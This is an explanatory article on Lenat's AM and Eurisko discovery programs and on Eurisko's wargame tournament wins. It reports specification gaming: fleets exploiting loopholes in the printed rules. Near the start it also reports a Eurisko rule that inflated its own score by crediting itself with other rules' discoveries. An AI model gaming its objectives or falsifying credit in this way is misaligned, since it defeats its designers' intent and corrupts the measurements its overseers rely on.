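# Eurisko and early discovery programs: is symbolic search benign?

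## What were AM and Eurisko, and how did they search?

Eurisko was a computer program that searched for new concepts and for new rules to guide its own search. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 and published his main account of it in 1983. It became known for two episodes. Fleets of imaginary warships that it helped to design won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting the game's rules, and one of Eurisko's own rules earned a near-maximum score by listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' results. On one view, called benign search here, a program that only searches for good answers has no aims of its own and does no harm by searching. Eurisko did little except search, so its history is a fair test of that view.

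Search here means generating candidates, scoring them, and using the scores to decide what to try next. A discovery program searches for concepts, conjectures or laws that seem worth having, rather than for the solution to a single problem, such as a good move in a given chess position. Lenat wrote two such programs. AM, the subject of his doctoral thesis, explored elementary mathematics. Its successor, Eurisko, worked in eight fields, including set theory, three-dimensional microchip design, simulated evolution, and the study of its own rules.

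### Heuristics, units and Worth

Heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided both programs. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) first defines a heuristic loosely, as a piece of knowledge that can suggest plausible actions or warn against implausible ones, then adds that a useful heuristic must also specify the situation in which its advice applies. Without conditions, the advice "compose two operations and study the result" applies to any pair of operations, and Lenat called it "an explosive" rather than a heuristic. The usable version applies only when the outputs of the first operation overlap heavily with the inputs of the second, both operations have a high score, and some further link connects them.

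Eurisko kept its knowledge in units. A unit is the record for one concept or one heuristic, and a slot is a named field in that record. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, the 1983 paper, printed the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the wargame. These are some of its slots:

| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | the classes to which energy guns belong |
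| Generalizations | Anything, Weapon | broader concepts, whose facts the unit inherits |
| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | a second unit, with the gun's chances of hitting |
| Worth (InitialWorth) | 100 (500) | how useful energy guns are on a ship, now and at the start |
| MyWorth (MyInitialWorth) | 400 (500) | how useful this record has been to Eurisko, now and at the start |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | of nine weapons examined, one was an energy gun |
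| FocusTask | FocusOnEnergyGun | the task of working on this unit |
| MyCreator | DLenat | the person who typed the unit in |

Worth is a score from 0 to 1000 for how valuable a concept or heuristic has proved. The prefix "My" marks facts about the record in the computer, so the energy gun has both a Worth for the weapon and a MyWorth for its record. MyWorth dropped from 500 to 400 because Eurisko spent some time on analogies between the energy gun and other weapons and found nothing useful. Worth dropped much further, to 100, because many tens of simulated battles showed that a ship could buy enough armour to make energy guns harmless, and fleets that relied on the guns lost. The battle simulator was the evaluator in this case, the part that supplies the scores used to guide a search.

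In the same run, Eurisko also attributed the energy gun's poor results to the wrong feature. Energy guns cannot hit at long range, and from this Eurisko derived the heuristic that a weapon unable to hit at all at one range is probably not worth having in numbers. Lenat thought the heuristic was a good one, but armour was the main reason for the losses. This was an error in credit assignment, the problem of deciding which feature or rule deserves the credit or blame for a result.

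The agenda is the list of proposed tasks, ranked by the reasons for doing them. FocusOnEnergyGun is one such task. When it reaches the top, Eurisko works on the energy gun using rules that generate variations, analogies and patterns. The task also has its own unit, which records when Eurisko worked on it, how long that took and what it produced. Other rules can use this history as data.

### AM: from sets to prime numbers

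Most of this machinery comes from AM. Lenat's thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program that started with 115 concepts of elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics (243 in his later papers). Most slots of most concepts were blank. AM repeatedly took the best-supported task from its agenda, which usually meant filling in one slot of one concept, and ran the heuristics that applied. Some heuristics proposed tasks, some carried them out, and some judged the results. A sufficiently interesting result became a new concept with a couple of dozen blank slots, so the number of possible tasks grew as the program ran.

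AM reached the prime numbers by a chain of such steps. It looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was to try a weaker version of any test that almost always fails. The weaker version here was "has the same length as", which is close to the idea of number. Once AM had numbers and multiplication, a heuristic for inverting interesting functions led to "divisors of". Another heuristic was to look at the inputs for which a function gives extreme outputs, so AM sorted numbers by how many divisors they have. Numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes. Lenat explained in his 1980 paper that a further pattern made this set worth keeping. Numbers with exactly three divisors, such as 4, 9 and 25, are all perfect squares, and their square roots are the primes.

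AM went on to conjecture that every number has a unique factorization into primes, and then Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It proved nothing, since it had no concept of proof. In its longest run, a couple of hours, it defined several hundred concepts, of which Lenat judged about half reasonable. None was new to mathematics, as Lenat acknowledged, though some were new to him. After that, the program made little progress.

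### Why AM worked, and why it stopped

Lenat at first credited AM's success to its heuristics. In 1980 he argued that they were not simply the discoveries written down in advance, because each discovery drew on more than thirty heuristics and almost every heuristic contributed to dozens of different discoveries. In his thesis he had also reported experiments that supported this view. AM withstood a good deal of deliberate mistuning, and it was almost as productive in plane geometry when he added a couple of dozen concepts from that field. On this account, AM stopped because its heuristics were fixed. Rules that suit sets work less well for number theory, so useful finds become rarer as the program moves away from its starting point.

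By 1983 he had a different explanation, and a less flattering one. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in Lisp, the usual language of AI research at the time. Lisp programs are nested lists, which is also the kind of data that Lisp programs handle, so one program can readily rewrite pieces of another. The definition of "set of sets" was a test of this kind:

```
(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s)
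            (EVERY s (Defn Set))))
```

The test succeeds if s is a set and every element of s is also a set. AM could generalize the concept by replacing Set with List throughout. The new code tests for lists of lists, which is a sensible concept, but AM had only swapped one word for another. It assumed that the altered code defined some related concept, and it set up a unit for that concept and looked for examples later.

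On this reading, AM searched a space of short Lisp tests rather than mathematical ideas, and it succeeded because so many short Lisp tests happen to define useful mathematics. Lenat wrote that, viewed this way, its success looks "much more like a fluke". This also explains AM's decline. Later concepts were built on earlier ones, so their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a random change to half a page of code rarely produces anything of value.

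Others doubted the original account. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as a case study in how AI research goes wrong when people build large, impressive-looking programs without stating clearly what theory the programs embody, so that nobody can build on the result. They granted that AM's performance was impressive but called its techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed directly after that article. They conceded in effect that the thesis had lacked the right explanation, since the reasons for AM's success became clearer only during the long attempt to make a program learn new heuristics. They now gave a crucial role to representation, the form in which a program stores its concepts, and asked where the meaning of a machine's discovery resides. The question applies to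 AM because it was a human reader who saw that a piece of the program's code meant "prime number".

The question matters most at the step from sets to numbers. Haase, who had partly rebuilt both of Lenat's programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced that step in *Discovery Systems* (1987) to CANONIZE, an operation Lenat had supplied among the starting concepts. CANONIZE takes two tests, one stricter than the other, and builds a standard form for the objects they compare. Given the tests "equal lists" and "lists of the same size", it replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T. A list of three things became three Ts, so any two lists of the same size became identical. AM now had a class of "bags of Ts", which Lenat named "Numbers".

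AM used CANONIZE exactly once, for this leap. Haase showed that AM could not have used it again, because the operation recognized only a handful of simple relations between lists and its product had no internal structure for the operation to work on. He concluded that a discovery program keeps going only if it can feed its new concepts back into the process that made them. His finding also weakens Lenat's argument from the shared use of heuristics. Most of AM's rules may well have contributed to dozens of discoveries, but all its arithmetic depended on a step that came from a special-purpose operation and a human label.

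For decades, outsiders had little chance to check such matters against the code. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files of both programs turned up in November 2023 in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, where a password had protected them while Lenat was alive. seveno4 gives instructions in *EURISKO* for running the recovered program on a modern computer.

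### What Eurisko added

If AM failed because it lacked new heuristics, the obvious remedy was to let a program discover some. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, described a model of discovery that did this. AM already had the basic cycle of gathering data about a new concept, looking for regularities, forming and testing hypotheses, and defining new concepts that make the best hypotheses shorter to state. Lenat added two rarer steps. The program must occasionally distil its experience into new heuristics and, more rarely still, change how it represents its knowledge. Heuristics would guide every step, including these two.

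AM could not have taken those steps. Greiner (1981) pointed out in *Overview of EURISKO* that AM had no means of reasoning about its own internal functions, such as the ones that computed how interesting a concept was, let alone of changing them. In Eurisko every heuristic became a unit with slots, like the energy gun. Because this made heuristics concepts too, a rule that creates, generalizes or specializes concepts could also work on other heuristics. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. Eurisko later created one anyway, mainly on aesthetic grounds, and kept it because it detected that such a rule usually took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. It takes longer because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts with a rule to find out whether the rule is any good.

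Lenat also put the program's control procedure into units, so that Eurisko could in principle rewrite the way it ran. He reported that its attempts to modify its own control code "always resulted in bugs". The arrangement did have more modest benefits, since the program could explain what it was doing and detect when it was running in circles. Eurisko did make useful changes to its concepts, heuristics and slots, but Greiner noted in March 1981 that human users still made almost all the significant changes to the system.

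### Topic, task, rule

Eurisko ran as three loops, one inside another, and each loop had the same form: select something, work on it, review the outcome.

Eurisko's outermost loop selected a topic, a broad field such as number theory or games. There were eight topics at first, and the program would stay with one for minutes or, rarely, days of computing time. AM had a single agenda, but Eurisko gave each topic its own, because discoveries tend to come in bursts with dull stretches between them, and a program that dropped a field at the first dull stretch would find only the obvious results. Eurisko followed the links between units to place new tasks on the right agendas. For instance, it traced a task about palindromes from "palindrome" up to "numbers" and "symmetric constructs", then added it to the agendas of both number theory and aesthetics. If an agenda grew to more than four times the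 average length, a heuristic proposed splitting it. In one run, Eurisko split the wargame off from the other games, then merged the two agendas again days later, when it had run out of things to try.

The middle loop selects a task. Reasons become outdated while a task waits, so the program first recalculates the rating of the task at the top of the list. If that rating has fallen below the second task's, the program puts the first task back in the list and checks the next one the same way. It doesn't need to recalculate the whole list, because waiting almost never raises a rating. A user's request joins the same list as a task with a very high, but not infinite, priority.

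Once Eurisko has a task, its innermost loop selects heuristics to carry it out. The candidates are those attached to the concept in question or to one of its generalizations, which keeps their number small. Each has a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a slower test of whether it really is. When time is short, the program checks early whether a rule would take too long; for a vital task, it may skip that check. Other things being equal, it chooses specific rules over general ones, fast rules over slow ones, and rules with high Worth over those with low Worth. Worth therefore influences which rules run next, as well as recording past success.

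After each task, the program ran a review, which Lenat called a post-mortem. It checked how many rules had succeeded, how much time and memory they had used, and whether the task was worth putting back on the agenda, and for what reasons. A failed task usually went back on the agenda with some new tasks that might help it succeed, and if any of those succeeded, the original task's priority rose. Reviews of single rules only recorded the time and space used and the new units created.

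### Why small slots made mutation productive

For several years, the project's central idea of applying heuristics to other heuristics failed. The results were nearly always useless, and often worse than useless. Lenat eventually concluded that the explanation he had found for AM applied here too. A heuristic then had two slots that mattered, IF and THEN, and each held one large block of Lisp code, sometimes more than a page long. Operations that worked well on two-line definitions of mathematical concepts failed on these blocks, because a blind change to a page of code almost always breaks it.

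Lenat solved this by splitting the large blocks of code in the IF and THEN slots among more specific slots. He noticed, for example, that many rules ended by printing something, so he made a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved their printing code into it. The code could be shorter there because the slot supplied the common details. He did the same for other kinds of tests and actions until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3.

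The gain comes partly from shortness and partly from the limits a specialized slot puts on its contents. If a piece of code sits in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, then it creates units, probably by copying existing units with some changes, and it should take about ten seconds for each. A rule that alters the code can use this information, so the altered code will usually still do something meaningful of the same kind. In AM, simple edits tended to give useful results because Lisp happened to be close to mathematics. For heuristics, Lenat had to design a representation in which this was also true. Eurisko needed new slots to keep it true in new fields, and on average it defined one for every seven heuristics it found.

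Lenat wrote that "a high percentage" of Eurisko's new heuristics were now good, but he didn't give the percentage. He also admitted that his argument was circular, since he had drawn his criteria for success from the same runs he used them to explain. The results he reported for mathematics were modest. Eurisko started with about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand and kept 200 as interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. It found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat's best evidence that heuristics were worth having comes from simulated evolution, where he could compare runs with and without them. The simulated animals made almost no progress through random mutation, but they improved rapidly when Eurisko had rules for which traits to change together, such as a weaker defence and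 a keener sense for nearby predators.

### One full cycle: H12

One episode from the field of heuristics itself shows all the parts working together. It involves a rule labeled H12, which Eurisko had used many times.

That record of use satisfied the conditions of another heuristic: if an operator has often been used successfully, try to generalize it. This heuristic was written for operators, but Eurisko treats heuristics as a kind of operator, so it applied to H12. It added a task to the agenda to find generalizations of H12, and the task eventually reached the top.

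Many rules were relevant to it and produced variants. One of these rules worked on the slot If-Potentially-Relevant, which holds the quick first test. In H12, this test was a list of conditions joined by AND, so all of them had to hold. The rule replaced AND with OR, so any one of them was enough. In logic this is a proper generalization, because the new test succeeds whenever the old one did and in other cases too. Eurisko stored the result as a new heuristic, H12′.

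H12′ passed its quick test far more often than H12 did, but it passed the slower test, for true relevance, no more often, and its quick test was no faster. The change only made the program run the slower test more often and fail it. Eurisko detected this and deleted H12′.

Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake if it had existed earlier. One was never to replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic, a second was never to generalize the If-Potentially-Relevant slot, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. All of them generalize from a single failure, and the third would forbid many harmless edits. Eurisko therefore gave each rule only a certain chance of being followed and recorded in detail how it performed. The first rule and a variant of the second eventually became permanent.

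The correction relied on the program's own measurements, so it depended on their accuracy. If the records had credited H12′ with successes it did not have, the same procedure would have kept the rule and used it more. The original design did not protect these records from the rules they were used to evaluate, because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code.

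## How did Eurisko's fleets win the wargame tournaments?

The battle simulator that lowered the Worth of the energy gun also tested whole fleets and design rules, and it followed the game's printed rules. The resulting fleets looked absurd to experienced players, but they won. Almost everything known about how this happened comes from Lenat himself, and some details and the program's share of the credit are open to doubt.

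### The game

*Trillion Credit Squadron* is a contest based on the space combat rules of *Traveller*, a science-fiction role-playing game. Each player has a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of warships. The publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, held a six-round knockout tournament at Origins, a national games convention, in San Mateo, California, over the 4 July weekend of 1981. According to *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog, this was one of three such competitions that year, and the three winners never played each other.

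The player first designs each ship by choosing its armour, engines, fuel, weapons, computer and other parameters, about fifty in all, many with around ten possible values. The choices involve trade-offs. Thicker armour costs money and adds weight, which makes the ship less agile unless it gets bigger engines, and bigger engines need more fuel. The player then combines up to 100 ships, which may all be different, into a fleet that has to meet further conditions. In *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a thread on a forum for *Traveller* players, collins355 lists the conditions for 1981, which included a cap on technology, a minimum range for the faster-than-light "jump" drive, and a requirement that ships with at least a tenth of the fleet's fuel capacity be able to collect fuel from the atmosphere of a gas giant.

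Fifty parameters with ten values each would allow 10^50 different ships before illegal designs are excluded. That is too many to check, even by computer.

Players have much less to decide once two fleets meet. Each player divides the ships between a front line that fights and a reserve behind it, then picks targets. In *HG Starships*, a 1995 mailing-list discussion, Munn, Clark and other players complained that the combat rules left very little room for manoeuvre. This appealed to Lenat. If fleet design settles most battles, a program that searches for good designs can win without any skill in tactics.

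The game's designers had searched the same space with a detailed linear programming model, a standard way of finding the best mix of things under fixed constraints. They concluded from it that the best fleet had about twenty huge ships. Most entrants arrived at something similar. Lenat did too at first, and he gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Each was fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one "spinal mount", a gun big enough to destroy another ship with a single shot.

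### From battles to design rules

Lenat encoded the game in Eurisko as 146 units, each about half a page long. The unit for the energy gun is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. Most of the units describe hardware and damage, such as missiles, meson guns, or the effect of a hit on the bridge. Two describe the activities of playing a game and running a simulation. Lenat also wrote three heuristics to manage the simulated battles. These checked whether a battle was over, projected a winner if one side's advantage kept growing, and called a draw if the relative strengths hardly changed for several rounds.

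Eurisko needed no special command to start playing. One of the new units represented fleet battles and had no examples, so a general heuristic, like the one that had led AM to look for examples of equal sets, proposed finding some. Lenat selected Games as the current topic, and Eurisko reached the task after first defining the difference between games and two-person games. An example of a fleet battle required two fleets and a fight between them, so Eurisko designed the fleets and simulated the fight, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.

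After each battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the winning and losing fleets and framed many general rules, each of which would by itself favour the winner. If the winning fleet had thicker armour and smaller ships, for example, the rules could include "prefer thick armour" and "prefer small ships". Eurisko first tested the rules against its records of earlier battles, which was quick. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, in this case large ships with thick armour and small ships with thin armour, and had them fight. Sometimes the results went in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth somewhat, and tried a very different design next, on the assumption that it was stuck among designs that were only locally good.

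Eurisko created new fleets by mutation, changing features such as the number of ships, their size and their weapons, and it discarded illegal fleets before simulating them. The changes were random at first. Eurisko then found that more ships, more armour and smaller ships each improved a fleet, and it turned these lessons into design rules that narrowed later mutations. Lenat wrote that it also relied heavily on the heuristic about extreme outputs that had led AM to the primes. Early on, this heuristic led Eurisko to try ships with extreme values of agility, armour or variety of weapons.

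The runs usually lasted all night. In the morning Lenat removed heuristics he judged invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. By the time he wrote his paper in 1982, the work had taken 1,300 hours of computing on a Xerox 1100, a personal Lisp machine. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's article based partly on an interview with Lenat, reports about 10,000 battles before the first tournament. If both figures are right, the average battle took eight minutes at most.

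### The fleet of 1981

Over many battles, the ships in the winning fleet gradually became less agile and more heavily armoured, and large numbers of small missile weapons replaced their spinal guns. Other features came from accidents. In one simulation, an otherwise awful fleet included a small, unarmoured and very agile lifeboat. It was the only survivor on its side, but the nearly victorious enemy failed to hit it round after round. Eurisko adopted the rule that every fleet should include such a ship, and another, very general rule led Eurisko to look for a ship that could destroy one.

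The search found a ship design that was just accurate enough to hit a lifeboat, if an opponent brought one, but useless for almost anything else. The ship was moderate in size and had no armour, the slowest possible engines, the largest possible guidance computer and a single enormous accelerator. Players usually ignored this weapon because its broad beam does nothing to large armoured ships, but it is very easy to aim. An ordinary warship would quickly destroy the new ship.

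The *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, the game's magazine, printed the complete fleet of six classes, and Munn and colleagues reproduced the designs. In the armour codes, later letters mean heavier armour. The roles are partly the interpretation of players who have studied the list.

| Class | Number | Tons | Agility | Armour | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | J | missile ship, the bulk of the fleet |
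| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | B | tanker, also armed with missiles |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | E | carrier of a large meson gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | B | killer of lifeboats |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | J | the "lifeboat" |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | A | small fighter |

That makes 96 ships. The details differ slightly from Lenat's description, in which one ship was unhittable and the lifeboat killers had no armour. At the listed prices, the 75 main ships cost 977 billion credits and the whole fleet about 1.23 trillion, which is over the budget. A discount of a fifth for ships built in series would bring the total within it, so the tournament probably allowed a similar discount.

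The main ship is cheap for its size because its hull is a hollowed-out asteroid, according to *Note to Self*. The players who discussed the list with collins355 thought the ship's armour could resist everything except meson guns, which were available as spinal mounts.

Lenat wrote that Eurisko learned a very general lesson, that the right choice in almost every decision about a fleet was "a nearly—but not quite—extreme solution". The main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum. Besides their missiles, they carried one weapon of each small type, rather than none or many. The fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100. This "nearly extreme" heuristic became important a year later because it did not depend on any particular ship.

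### Why 96 small ships beat 20 large ones

In a typical tournament battle, as Lenat described it, the enemy had 20 ships and Eurisko had 96. In the first exchange of fire, most of the 20 sank one ship each, about 15 in all, while Eurisko's fleet sank about 5. That left 15 enemy ships against Eurisko's 81. The second exchange left 11 against 70, two more left 1 against 46, and a fifth ended the battle. The loss rates in this table are this report's calculations from his figures.

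| Exchange | Enemy ships at start | Eurisko ships at start | Eurisko losses (per enemy ship, per exchange) | Enemy losses (per Eurisko ship, per exchange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 96 | 15 (0.75) | 5 (0.052) |
| 2 | 15 | 81 | 11 (0.73) | 4 (0.049) |
| 3 and 4 | 11 | 70 | 24 (at least 1.09) | 10 (0.07 to 0.09) |
| 5 | 1 | 46 | not given | 1 |

In the first exchange, each of the enemy's large ships sank about 14 times as many opponents as each of Eurisko's ships did. With equal budgets, a large ship cost on average only 4.8 times as much, so the enemy also sank more ships for its money. Eurisko lost 15 ships and sank 5, but its losses were only 16 percent of its fleet, while the enemy lost a quarter of its own. The enemy therefore lost firepower faster, and its fire was a quarter weaker in the second exchange.

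A fleet's strength grows with the square of the number of ships in it, a result known as Lanchester's square law. Let E be the number of Eurisko's ships and M the number of large enemy ships. Let a be the number of ships that each large ship sinks per exchange, and b the number that each of Eurisko's ships sinks. If the firing is continuous, E falls at the rate aM and M falls at the rate bE. Then bE² and aM² fall at the same rate, 2abEM, so the difference between them never changes, and the side that starts with the larger quantity wins. With the rates from the first exchange, Eurisko starts with 0.052 × 96², or about 480, and the enemy with 0.75 × 20², or 300. Having 4.8 times as many ships gives Eurisko a 23-fold advantage, which outweighs the enemy's 14-fold advantage in ships sunk per ship. At these rates, 76 ships would have been enough for a draw.

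The calculation assumes that all 96 ships fired, as Lenat told it, although he also said that the specialized ships could stay out of the front line. If only the 75 missile ships fired, Eurisko still wins the comparison, 375 to 300.

The rules made large ships even less suitable for this fight. They allowed only one spinal mount per ship, as a contributor to Munn and colleagues' discussion noted. If a large ship's lighter weapons could not get through its opponents' armour, it could sink at most one of them per exchange, however powerful its spinal mount. The sinking rates in the first two exchanges, about three quarters of a ship, fit this limit well.

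The later figures do not fit it. Constant rates would have left about 4 enemy ships and 56 of Eurisko's after four exchanges, instead of 1 and 46, so both sides were losing ships faster by then. In the third and fourth exchanges, at most 11 enemy ships sank 24 of Eurisko's, which is more than one each per exchange even if all 11 survived to fire twice. Perhaps lighter weapons could by then finish off ships that earlier hits had weakened. Lenat did not explain the change, and his numbers were approximate.

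Few opponents let a battle run that long. Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and the later ones resigned in the first or second exchange. Most battles between other players took two to four hours, but most of Eurisko's were over in minutes. After each victory, the rules restored the winner's fleet to its original state.

The final was different because the other finalist had a similar fleet, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. However, he had no lifeboat and nothing that could hit one. Lenat pointed out to him that if Eurisko began to lose, Lenat could leave the lifeboat alone in the front line, withdraw everything else for repairs, and then in effect start the battle again, as often as he needed to win. Even if the fleets were so evenly matched that each new start was a coin toss, five starts would give him a 97 percent chance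 of winning at least one. The opponent did a few calculations of his own and surrendered before the lifeboat had entered the battle.

### The loopholes

That manoeuvre was an example of rule exploitation, which means scoring well by following the rules literally in a way their designers did not intend. AI researchers also call this specification gaming. Lenat described several other cases, and the simplest concerns the crew.

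When a hit killed crew members, the rules reduced the crew to the largest power of ten below its current size, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first crew hit left 100, which was still enough to keep the ship fighting normally. A crew of 99 or 100 would have fallen to 10. The two extra people cancelled the effect of one hit, though a second would have left only 10. No crew in the printed 1981 list is 101, but the list omits the figure for the Cisor class.

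The "one weapon of each type" had a similar purpose. Most of the ships carried a single laser among fifty or so weapon batteries, and Lenat wrote that it was there only to absorb damage. A player in Munn and colleagues' discussion suspected that this worked because the defender could choose which system in a category to lose, and so could give up a useless laser instead of a missile battery when the weapons were hit.

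Two further tricks came from a heuristic that Eurisko also used in mathematics, which was to take any function of two inputs of the same kind and give it the same input twice. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. In the wargame, a carrier normally brings fighters to the battle, but Lenat described a case where the carrier and the fighter are the same ship. Each fighter had just enough equipment to get itself to the battle and dropped that equipment on arrival. Eurisko had first found this tactic more or less by accident and had not recognized its importance.

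The same heuristic merged warships with fuel tenders. The rules required a fleet to keep a certain share of its tonnage out of the fighting as tenders. If the tenders were warships, they could trade places with damaged ships on the front line. The rules explicitly allowed this exchange, but players had used it only in desperation near the end of a battle, when they had little left except tenders. The printed fleet is consistent with this account. By this report's own calculation, the four Garters hold about 6 percent of the fleet's internal fuel capacity, too little to meet the refuelling condition. The only other ships with hulls suitable for skimming a gas giant are the three Quellers, the warships meant to kill lifeboats. They hold another 7 percent and seem to have counted as tankers on paper.

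Some of the fleet's weaknesses did not matter because only the battle counted in the tournament. A player who studied the fleet list for Munn and colleagues noticed that no ship could jump without drop tanks, which are external fuel tanks that a ship can jettison. In a longer campaign, an enemy could shoot off the tanks, retreat to a safe distance and wait thirty days for the fleet to run out of fuel.

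### New rules, new fleet

The tournament directors were unhappy that such a strange fleet had won and that a similar one had come second. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a February 1982 draft of the rule changes, Housman (1982) observed that "Rocks" and the nuclear missile had won the 1981 tournaments, rather than ships shaped like Star Destroyers, and that some games had lasted more than 400 turns without a result. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers announced the final rules only about a week before the next tournament, which would not have been enough time for Eurisko to arrive at a winning fleet in the first year.

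The new rules banned repairing damaged ships, which made an unhittable ship almost worthless because the rest of the fleet could no longer recover behind it. They also outlawed the self-transporting fighter, slowed the swapping of ships between the front line and the reserve, and made large weapons much cheaper. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility.

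Many of Eurisko's best designs and design rules were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still held. The "nearly extreme" heuristic quickly led to a ship with practically no defence, the reverse of the lifeboat, which had practically no offence. This ship became a key part of the new fleet. Most of the fleet went from slow and heavily armoured in 1981 to very fast and unarmoured in 1982. It still had no large weapons, despite the lower prices. Experienced players had jeered at the first fleet for its lack of big guns, and they jeered at the second for lacking armour as well.

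Eurisko won again at the University of Maryland. In the final, the opponent resigned without firing a shot because of the heavily armed, defenceless ships. Lenat gave no figures from which to work through this fleet's battles, and *Note to Self* reports failing to find a list of its ships. In his paper, Lenat looked ahead to the July 1983 tournament, which was to ban drop tanks and force another complete redesign. He did not enter a third time, and by 1984 he was telling Johnson that the organizers had asked him to stay away and had said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

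Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found anomalies and "unrealistic loopholes" in the rules, and that little of this was likely to apply to real naval warfare. He thought the game's lack of realism had helped Eurisko. Other players borrowed ideas that work in real life and ended up with the reasonable fleets that the rules' authors expected, while Eurisko, which had no common sense, had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like. He saw nothing wrong with using loopholes, because the goal had been to win the tournament.

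## How reliable is the tournament story, and how much of the win was the program's?

The best evidence for the 1981 win is a report on the competition by a writer named Wiseman, printed in the game's own magazine. Lenat refers readers to it for details of the victory and the full fleet list. The 1982 win is less well documented because that fleet's list is missing, but even the harshest critics of the story accept that Lenat won both times.

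The list of ships Lenat entered doesn't show how he arrived at them. We have only his word for the overnight runs, the accidental discovery of the lifeboat, the rules that Eurisko drew from its battles, and the program's share of the credit.

### Sixty percent Lenat

Lenat split the credit for the win "about 60/40%" in his own favour, and added that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognized the importance of most of them. He recognized the importance of the rest and sometimes caught flaws in the rules that Eurisko would have taken a very long time to correct.

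Before the first simulated battle, Lenat chose the topic, encoded the game and supplied a starting fleet. He then reviewed the runs about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting some heuristics and rewarding others. The 1,300 hours of computing allow for about 108 reviews over the two years. If rewarding a heuristic meant raising its Worth, as seems likely, each review also changed what the program did the following night, because Eurisko preferred heuristics with high Worth. In that case, Lenat was a second evaluator alongside the battle simulator.

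The percentages are an impression. Lenat did not report running the fleet search without anyone pruning its rules, or trying to design a fleet without the search. In his work on simulated evolution, however, he had compared runs with and without heuristics.

If the rest of Lenat's account is accurate, the program contributed more than clerical work to the win. Its search ended with nearly the opposite of the fleet he had given it. He also wrote that nobody connected with the program had played or watched the game before the tournament, and that there were no practice rounds, so he had no experience of play to draw on.

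However, the runner-up in 1981 designed a similar fleet, apparently without such a program. *Note to Self* argues that this fleet would also have beaten every conventional fleet. Evidently a person could find the main design, though perhaps not the lifeboat.

Later accounts gave the program more of the credit. In 1984 Johnson wrote that Eurisko designed the fleet on principles it had discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor". That description gives Eurisko more credit than a forty percent share would justify.

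### Ships that sank themselves

Critics on internet forums have gone further, arguing mostly from the printed rulebooks that parts of the story were made up. Housman, who ran some of the tournaments, drafted rule changes after the 1981 season for his own reasons, so his draft is a partial check on both sides. Two people identified only as BE and THS added comments to it.

One critic objects that a damaged ship could not have sunk itself to preserve the fleet's agility, because the rules let ships fire only on the enemy. But Lenat described this trick as a loophole that the 1982 changes had opened, so we can't tell from the original rulebooks whether it was allowed. Housman's draft would have let a player abandon a damaged ship, and a comment by BE adds that only ships in the battle line, in the reserve or on a raid behind enemy lines count towards the fleet's agility. Unless the final rules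 differed, it is plausible that a player wanted to get rid of crippled ships, as Lenat said. But it is doubtful that the player did so by shooting them, since they could simply be abandoned.

Lenat mentioned the trick in half a sentence, as an example of a new loophole, and did not say that his fleet used it. Later retellings have made more of it. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a thread on a forum for *Traveller* players, the first poster credits the computer with discovering the trick and asks whether any other details of the event survive.

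### The lifeboat and the fuel tenders

Lenat called the lifeboat "purely defensive" and said it could keep a battle going forever. The same critic replies that under the tournament rules a fleet lost once it had no weapons left to fire, so an unarmed survivor could not guarantee a draw. A comment in Housman's draft does list the lack of any ship "capable of offensive fire" as grounds for automatic defeat.

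However, the lifeboat was armed. The published list gives the Wasp class the weapons code 00009, and according to the key in *Note to Self*, the fifth digit stands for missiles. The Wasp carried one missile battery, so a fleet reduced to Wasps could still fire. The objection fails, though Lenat's description of the ship was also wrong, or at least imprecise.

Housman independently confirms much of the rest. He complained that some ships were statistically impossible to hit, that repairs were "unrealistically rapid", and that one game had run to 550 rounds without a result. A player could plausibly have repaired a damaged fleet while hiding it behind such a ship. Housman added that only a spinal mount could kill such a fighter, and that most of Eurisko's opponents had one on every ship. So the lifeboat may have been less safe against them than against the other finalist, who had few large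 weapons.

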